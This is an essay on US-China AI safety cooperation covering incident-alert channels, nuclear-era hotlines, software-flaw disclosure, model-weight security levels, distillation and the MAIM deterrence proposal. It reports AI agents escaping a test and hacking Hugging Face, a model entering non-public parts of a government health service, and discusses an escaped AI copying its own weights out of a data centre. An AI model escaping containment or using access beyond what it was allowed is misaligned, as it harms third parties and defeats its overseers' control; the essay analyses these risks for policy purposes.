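The US and Chinese governments held no official AI talks for more than two years after May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In late November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* still asked how the two countries would carry out these plans.

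American supporters of the dialogue do not want it to become a negotiation. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and would have the dialogue cover methods for testing models before release, training them to behave as intended and confining them to safe environments, but not export controls. This approach suits safety research because a country that benefits from its rival's safety does not need a concession in return for helping. It is less suited to a slowdown, which each side may accept only if the other does the same.

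The United States could also learn from the exchange. China has four years of experience registering and testing AI models under detailed regulations, and Sheehan thinks the next advance in safety could come from either country. The former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also value the talks for the insight they give Washington into China's progress and vulnerabilities. China can learn the same things about the United States, and if either side treats the meetings mainly as a source of intelligence, experts will be told to say less.

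Much also depends on who attends the talks. At the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards trade and politics. MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send senior officials along with experts who understand the models. If Ding is right about the nuclear exchanges, those experts should start working together on simple methods now, because they will need an established relationship before either government lets them share complicated methods.

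## Should a country warn its rivals about AI accidents and software weaknesses?

A safety method can stay useful for years, but a warning may be of little use after a few hours. A warning also has disadvantages for the government that sends it, and it mostly protects other countries' citizens. A government that reports an accident in its own laboratory admits a failure and may reveal what its newest models can do. If it reports an accident in a rival's laboratory, it may reveal how it found out. If it reports a flaw in common software, it loses the chance to spy through that flaw.

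### How the US-China channel came about

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the tone was fairly positive, but the meeting produced no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US chip controls. In ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, a veteran American diplomat says past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were disrupted by unrelated disputes.

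The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two governments, which the White House did not formally confirm. Trump told Fox News it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had the narrower aim of a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors.

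On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The timing was poor because, twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

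China agreed within the week, and after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's state news agency, Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence throughout *Urgent* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

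Bessent said on 10 November that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and reportedly agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI. No published text explains the phrase, apart from the statement on human involvement in military decisions. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

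The two countries have agreed that there should be a channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

Before the September summit, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposed a voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts, leaving blame and intelligence to other forums. Civilian agencies would run it, with the State Department and CAISI representing the United States and the foreign ministry and internet regulator representing China. The paper defines an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system endangers life or property badly enough to require an urgent, large-scale response.

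### What an alert about Hugging Face would have said

OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models. Lim and Kok describe a swarm of 700 agents acting on its own. Chinese companies also publish their models there, so Beijing had reason to ask whether the agents had altered any files or reached any other systems.

Suppose the channel had existed and Washington had used it before OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A complete alert would have contained these items:

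| Part of the alert | Use to Beijing | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Agents left a test and attacked outside systems, and nobody ordered it | Avoid mistaking an intrusion for an American operation | An American laboratory lost control of its agents |
| Network addresses and traces of the intrusion | Search Chinese networks for the same agents | Little, once the agents are off |
| Whether any agents are still running | Decide whether to disconnect important systems | How fast OpenAI notices and stops a breakout |
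| The software flaws that the agents used | Close the same holes | A way into every system that still has them |
| The model's abilities | Judge how bad the next incident could be | The state of unreleased American technology |

China would have needed the first three items immediately. Sharing them would also have given away the least, and OpenAI's announcement made the most embarrassing one public anyway. The United States could have withheld details of the software flaws until developers had fixed them, and never described the model beyond what the attack revealed. In this case the conflict between national security and everyone's safety looks small, because the useful part of the warning contains few secrets.

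It is less certain that anyone would have sent it. The incident might not have met Elmgren and Koh's definition, since it needed no large-scale response, and officials could have doubted that it threatened national security. Yet an accident that does little damage is the best chance to learn before a worse one. An urgent line should probably have a high threshold so that people take its alerts seriously, and near misses should go to the regular, non-emergency exchanges that Elmgren and Koh also want.

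The government must also learn of an accident before it can warn anyone. Elmgren and Koh describe domestic incident reporting as underdeveloped in both countries, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, notes that the plan has no role for private companies. OpenAI has said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, but that it found no sign the model reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, US officials might have first learned of the incident from Beijing's complaint.

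A recipient may not believe the alert, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. In a hypothetical case, Beijing finds an American AI agent in its networks and initially sees a 20 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Washington sends alerts for 90 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, for 30 percent of attacks, an alert lowers that chance to about 8 percent. If Washington sent alerts equally often for attacks and accidents, an alert would not change Beijing's estimate.

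With the same numbers, an intrusion without an alert raises Beijing's suspicion from 20 percent to 64 percent. So once a warning channel works well, a company that hides an accident from its own government can make its country look like an attacker.

### Hotlines that worked and calls that nobody took

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during Israel's war with its neighbours. Washington used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that the Soviets would not think the aircraft were joining the war. A 1971 agreement then set a much clearer threshold than "serious incident" by requiring each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear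 detonation and create a risk of nuclear war.

China and the United States have had a presidential hotline since 1998, but China has not always answered it. Calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called a mistake, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The two defence ministries later set up their own telephone link, but Elmgren and Koh report that a call on it requires 48 hours' notice. China left this link unused when House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

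The problem was political rather than a fault in the equipment. A leader who takes such a call has to speak before colleagues have agreed on a position, and refusing it is also a way to show anger. An AI channel between technical staff could avoid some of this, because the person on duty would only have to confirm receipt and pass on the facts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only that the two sides acknowledge they are both vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust.

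Duty officers need practice, which is a good argument for using warning channels routinely. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take as their model the two countries' regular military talks on safety at sea. They think those talks show that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. A warning can also fail to reach the people who need it within the government that receives it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

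The closest precedent for warning rivals about AI accidents is a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly about the explosion until two days after it happened, when Swedish instruments had already detected the radiation. The convention obliges its members to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries' safety, including the time, place and nature of the accident. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though the United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear powers have said they would do so. Neighbouring countries can measure radiation, which helps to enforce the convention, but an AI agent in a foreign network may leave no trace that anyone recognises.

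### What the CIA knew about Kyshtym

A country can also learn of an accident that its rival is hiding. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, after its cooling failed and the waste heated up and dried out. Fallout spread over thousands of square kilometres, and the authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people away without telling most of them why. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

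The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The following year, the CIA released papers to a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The papers showed that the agency had collected reports of a serious nuclear accident in the area many years earlier and kept them secret.

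Critics concluded that the CIA had wanted to protect the young American nuclear industry from bad publicity. This is plausible but unproven, and the CIA also had reason to stay silent because publishing the reports could have exposed its informants. It is also unclear how much a warning would have helped. The informants' accounts were vague and partly contradictory, and the Soviet authorities already knew which villages were in danger. Engineers elsewhere probably lost the most from the silence. The United States was storing similar waste in tanks, and its engineers would have benefited from knowing that a cooling failure could cause an explosion.

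An intelligence agency that learned a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an AI system would have the same reasons to stay quiet. It could protect its source by sharing only the lesson, for example that a certain kind of test environment fails to contain a certain kind of agent. If the danger were already spreading across borders, sharing the lesson would not be enough, and containing the danger would matter much more than protecting one source.

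### Using a flaw or fixing it

Governments routinely face this decision when they find weaknesses in software. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An intelligence agency that finds one can use it to break into a rival's computers, or it can tell the maker, who can then release an update that protects everyone who installs it, including the rival.

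In 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Officials from the security agencies and from civilian departments such as commerce and energy consider how widely people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence and how likely others are to find it. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and officials must review any flaw they keep secret every year. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has much to gain from keeping flaws secret, provides the secretariat.

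The best-known failure involves EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 after a warning from the agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool in April. In May, the tool was used in WannaCry, an attack that the US government blamed on North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Many of the victims had not installed the fix released two months earlier, which shows that disclosure does not protect people who cannot or do not act on it.

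How long a country can safely keep a software flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, used a private collection of flaws to estimate that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, estimated 15 to 20 percent, using flaws in browsers and phones that many researchers were searching for. Over five years, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is about 25 percent at a constant annual rate of 5.7 percent and 67 percent at a rate of 20 percent.

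Both estimates predate AI models that search for flaws. If several countries run similar models over the same code, they will often find the same flaws. If the chance of rediscovery were, hypothetically, 10 percent a month, it would be 72 percent over a year. At that rate, even a purely selfish government could expect to lose more than it gained by keeping secret a flaw in software its own citizens use. AI should therefore reduce the conflict between national security and everyone's safety in this area.

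National security and the safety of humanity still diverge when only the rival uses the software. An American agency has a strong reason to keep a flaw in a Chinese industrial controller secret, and doing so puts no American systems at risk. Most such flaws have no bearing on a global catastrophe. The exceptions are flaws that could let a terrorist or an uncontrolled AI into a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, a nuclear command network or the systems that confine a powerful model. A government that took the safety of humanity seriously would report those flaws even to an enemy.

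Privately warning a Chinese company about a flaw in its product may give Chinese spies a way into the same product abroad before a fix exists. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry shares these reports with China's main civilian intelligence service.

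### Mythos Preview and those left out

In April 2026 Anthropic found that its new model, Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking. It did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but less clear evidence that it was better at finding them.

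The benefits reached well beyond this circle, because everyone who updates Firefox gets the bug fixes that Mythos made possible. But most countries had no member in the circle, and a bank, hospital or power company outside it still had nobody to check its custom software. Such an organisation may also run old equipment that no longer gets updates. When the maker of a common program publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then target anyone who has not installed the fix.

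The argument for a limited release is that it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the tool. In this case, defenders had about five months before an open-weight Chinese model could build attack tools about as well as the restricted one. That is enough time to fix a browser, but hardly enough to replace a power grid's control system. Access should also widen as the advantage runs out, because withholding the model from a hospital in Kenya protects nobody once criminals can download one that is just as capable.

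A good compromise is to treat the model, the flaws and the fixes differently. Few organisations need the model itself. The details of a flaw should go first to whoever can repair it, with a deadline before publication. Google's Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days. The fix should go to everyone at the same time, including China. Anthropic and its partners could also use the model to test important software from countries without access to it, and send the results to the software's makers. The 48-hour rule is a reason to have a fix or workaround ready before sending a report to a Chinese maker.

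### Broken codes

A flaw in a cryptographic method is harder to deal with than a bug in a browser, because thousands of products may use the method and replacing it takes years. AI found several such flaws in 2026. In July, Anthropic published an attack found by Mythos Preview that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Publishing the attack put no users at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

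On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which rests on hard problems about regular grids of points and is the main replacement for codes that a quantum computer could break. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than anyone had thought possible. A panel of cryptographers found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that this attack does not break the new US standards, but they expected it to improve. The attack needs a powerful quantum computer, which nobody is known to have, so publishing it gave defenders in every country a long warning at little immediate risk.

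The unpublished discoveries are harder to judge. That same week, US officials urged organisations to move faster to the new standards because of separate findings about cryptography already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed these findings were unrelated to Anthropic's papers. Officials have told the public to switch without explaining the weakness. If the attack works on ordinary computers, this limited disclosure is sensible, because a full description would help attackers immediately and most users could not switch for years.

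Designers can protect users against an attack without disclosing it. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful method for breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened a new US encryption standard against it without explaining how, so users were already protected when academics published the method in about 1990. But people who follow secret advice cannot easily tell whether it makes a code stronger or weaker. The NSA had also favoured a short key for the same standard, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in less than three days.

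Foreign governments have more reason than most to distrust the advice, since the agencies that know about the unpublished findings may be using them to read other countries' messages. Washington and London could reduce that suspicion by letting independent cryptographers from several countries check the advice and by setting a date for publishing the method. They also have reason to act soon, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and decode them once it has the method. Switching to a better code later will not protect messages already recorded.

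## Does protecting AI projects from theft and sabotage serve both goals?

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. Protecting weights from theft therefore seems to serve both national security and the safety of humanity.

Protecting AI projects from theft keeps dangerous abilities away from terrorists, which protects people everywhere. If a rival government stole a model's weights, the leading country could lose its lead in a day, along with any plan to use that lead for safety work, and both countries would have more reason to skip safety precautions. Good security also helps contain an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Such a system might try to copy its own weights to computers the developers could not reach, and limits on outgoing data would hinder it as they would hinder a spy.

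Limits on outgoing data are practical because large models take up so much space. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the data centre's operators capped outgoing data at a megabyte per second, sending out a full copy would take more than 11 days, which would give them time to notice. Research methods are much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

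### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the standard reference on protecting weights. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
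|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

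The last two levels differ because even a great power can give its best people and tools to only a few operations. A laboratory at SL4 should withstand an ordinary attempt by a foreign intelligence service, but not one that the service has made a top priority. Even SL5 does not guarantee protection against a top-priority operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of detailed requirements published in 2026, defines the level as protection that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

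The speaker in *Security*, a talk released by the research group FAR.AI, points out that developers do not publish their security levels. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep copies of the weights on their own machines, though developers will probably confine them to data centres in future. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but said the new measures did not cover states that singled it out. Four months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, called security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". Anthropic has since fixed thousands of security problems, which is progress but also suggests how much there was to fix. It seems unlikely that any American developer has reached SL5 as of 2026, and some may be well short of SL4.

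Chinese laboratories may be harder to infiltrate. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold attributes this to their close ties with the government, which also faces fewer limits on surveillance at home. But leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so there is often less to steal.

### Copying a model through its answers

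A developer can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the stronger model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the copy gives it qᵢ, training reduces the sum of −pᵢ log qᵢ over all tokens, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A customer usually sees only the tokens that the model picked, but can roughly estimate the probabilities from a large number of answers.

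Even SL5 would not prevent distillation, because the copier uses the model as a paying customer would. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies also said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Daily Maverick (2026)), which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it.

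China denied the accusations the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called them groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It had responded similarly to earlier accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

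The ministry is right that distillation is common, since companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But that does not answer the charge that Chinese companies copied competitors' models without permission. The best evidence would be the American companies' account records, though publishing these could show copiers how the companies detect copying.

Distillation weakens a country's lead and can also make the world less safe. A company that copies a model's abilities avoids the cost of the original developer's research and safety work, as Just Security points out. The company can also leave the original model's refusals out of its training data. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in April that distillation can strip away safeguards, though Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) shows he meant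 those intended to keep answers politically neutral and truthful.

A developer can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they can use the model and blocking suspicious patterns of questions. These measures can also block safety researchers, who may send a model thousands of strange questions to find out when it misbehaves. Registering researchers and giving them separate accounts would solve much of this problem.

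### What tight security costs the world

For some of the most important safety work, outside researchers need more than a model's answers. To find out whether a model hides its aims, they may have to examine the numbers inside it while it runs, or retrain it and see what changes. They can't do this if a laboratory keeps all outsiders away from the weights. But they could do it without their own copy by sending test programs to run in the secure data centre and taking away only the results, once the laboratory had checked that these did not give away the weights. This would solve most of the problem for researchers whom the laboratory is willing to admit. It would do little for a Chinese expert who wanted to examine an American model, because a laboratory trying to keep out Chinese intelligence would be unlikely to let that expert's programs in.

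Tight security also slows safety work, because staff have to wait for permission, use isolated computers and do without convenient outside software. If it slowed all research equally, safety researchers would be little worse off, because dangerous systems would arrive later too. But they would fall behind if the laboratory gave quick access to the engineers who build models and made everyone else wait. Giving safety staff the same access would fix this without weakening security much. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for requirements that preserve productivity, though nobody yet knows how well they will work at a frontier laboratory.

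Another drawback of tight security is that it leaves fewer people in control of a powerful system. One way to prevent theft is to let very few employees access the weights, but those employees and their bosses could then misuse the model with few witnesses. Some security measures can reduce this danger. A laboratory at SL3 or above already has to guard against insiders, and its chief executive is one. If any unusual use of the weights needed approval from several people with different bosses, and left a record that none of them could erase, neither a spy nor an executive could act alone. The rule would bind top executives only if someone outside the company could inspect the record.

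Better design cannot so easily reassure a rival that can neither match the project nor see into it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to steal the results and put them to better use. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China would have no need to attack an American superintelligence project if it could still steal the weights late in the race, because it would never fall far behind. Strong security would make the United States safer from theft, but it would also give China more reason to stop the project by force.

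### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this danger to restrain states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

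The argument shares the Manhattan Trap's premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of good behaviour, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. They would therefore watch its project and act if it came close to succeeding. They would probably start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres or power supplies only as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to bid for dominance.

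Rivals can make this threat only if they can see the project and reach it. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the proposal, think rivals can do both today. Laboratories are poorly protected, the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt, and the largest data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a forecast and as something governments should stabilise. Governments would agree on the steps between a warning and a strike, discuss which projects they find intolerable, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid hardening their projects against sabotage. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country that could shield itself from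 retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so each side was safer if both remained vulnerable.

MAIM could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This is the most plausible route to a decisive lead, but it would also give people the least time to notice a dangerous flaw. A credible threat against such projects would make the leading state slow down, even if it cared only about its own power.

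### How well could rivals see a dangerous project?

MAIM can work only if, as Barnett and Scher put it, a state can detect a secret project and respond before the project succeeds. Suppose a rival has a chance q of noticing the project each month and needs r months to stop it, and the project takes b months. The chance of stopping it in time is 1 − (1 − q)^(b − r). If q is 20 percent and r is one month, the rival stops a year-long project 91 percent of the time and a three-month project only 36 percent. If the project takes a month or less, the rival is always too late.

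David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, thinks recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if waiting for recursion turned out to be too late. These are forecasts of something that has never happened, so neither side can be confident.

Arnold doubts that spies would know what to look for. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing than its American competitors. A government that counted only chips might miss such a breakthrough. It might also mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for dominance when the buyer was planning an ordinary cloud service.

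Most alarms could be false even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a real bid for dominance in any year, and a spy agency would detect 80 percent of real bids. If the agency also raised a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without a bid, about 70 percent of its alarms would be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no such threat.

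Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. States could also make their positions clearer over time through talks and small acts of sabotage. But AI takes over AI research gradually, whereas a blackout is obvious when it happens. AI already speeds up that research while people remain in charge. A rival would have to judge from outside when people no longer made any of the important decisions, and a government that wanted to avoid provoking it could advance in small steps.

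An American laboratory that found a Chinese agent inside it could not tell whether the agent was there to check for recursion, to copy the research or to do both. Security against theft would therefore also make it harder for the rival to confirm that nothing dangerous was going on. In the example above, if better security halved the rival's chance of noticing the project each month, its chance of stopping a year-long project would fall from 91 percent to 69 percent.

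### Would sabotage lead to war?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks some of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. For example, everyone would know who had launched a large missile attack, but a victim may not know who sabotaged its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this does not matter, because MAIM works by stopping a project and does not depend on punishing anyone. They are right that sabotage can stop a project even if the victim can't identify the saboteur, but the victim may still want to retaliate and could choose the wrong target. Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason than China to sabotage an American project, since Russia has little hope of competing in AI. If Russia did so and Washington blamed China, MAIM would have started a conflict between two countries that had both refrained from sabotage.

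Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still push a state towards less dangerous kinds of research and force it to spend money on defence. They also expect that few states would persist once their rivals showed they were willing to escalate. A state that ignored the threat would lose much more if the attack destroyed its data centres or started a war. The objection is therefore strongest against mild sabotage, which is safer but may not deter. It is weaker against violent attacks, but those could lead to nuclear war.

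Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That is a large risk to accept as part of a plan for stability, even though China might stop at cyberattacks and the outcome need not be war. Delaney's figures are one analyst's guesses, though he makes clear which assumptions matter.

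Sabotage also becomes less useful if developers no longer need a few very large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that research methods and chips would keep improving under MAIM, and that training could eventually spread over many smaller sites. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, since they hope only to gain some years for states to build a system of inspections.

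Those years would be valuable if developers used them to make AI safe, but MAIM does not ensure this. Barnett and Scher warn that MAIM would leave the world exposed to AI systems with the wrong aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that each government would want AI that could watch its rivals and prevail over them, which might encourage developers to build systems that seek power. They concede that governments would probably want such systems anyway.

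The most general defence of MAIM is that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone endorses the idea. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore blame many of the dangers on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal. This is a fair reply to critics who worry about premature attacks, because a frightened state could launch one without having heard of MAIM. It is a much weaker defence of the advice against hardening, because governments can choose to reject that advice.

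### Why a project cannot be both secure and exposed

RAND's levels measure protection against theft, but an attacker who can get in to copy the weights can often damage them too. As protection improves, a rival that wants to stop the project has fewer and more violent ways to do it:

| Protection | Who could still steal the weights | How a rival state could stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Leading intelligence services | Covertly, by hacking or sabotage |
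| SL4 | The most capable states, with great effort | Covertly, with great effort |
| SL5 in a large, visible data centre | Hardly anyone | Mainly by physical attack |
| SL5 at hidden or scattered sites | Hardly anyone | Perhaps not at all |

As a compromise, a state could guard the weights as well as possible but keep the data centre above ground, where a rival could still destroy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hacking and covert sabotage no longer worked, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, and a state that misread activity in one data centre might risk nuclear war to destroy it. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue SL5. Mueller writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that one cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

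Whether SL5 makes the world safer than SL4 depends partly on how likely the leading state is to bid for dominance, and on how dangerous an unstopped bid would be compared with a theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving from SL4 to SL5 cuts the chance that a rival steals the weights from 30 percent to 5, and the chance that the rival could covertly stop a bid from 60 percent to 10. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the leading state makes a bid, SL5 prevents a theft in 25 cases out of 100 and lets a bid go ahead that would otherwise have been stopped in five. The world is then safer with SL5 as long as a theft is more than a fifth as dangerous as an unstopped bid. If the chance of a bid is one in two, the theft has to be more dangerous than the bid. The calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war, which is a further reason to prefer SL5.

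The leading state would probably choose SL5 in either case, because it does not regard its own success as a threat. It would also want its rival's projects to stay easy to break into. If both governments followed this reasoning, each would have a project that the other could neither watch nor stop without violence.

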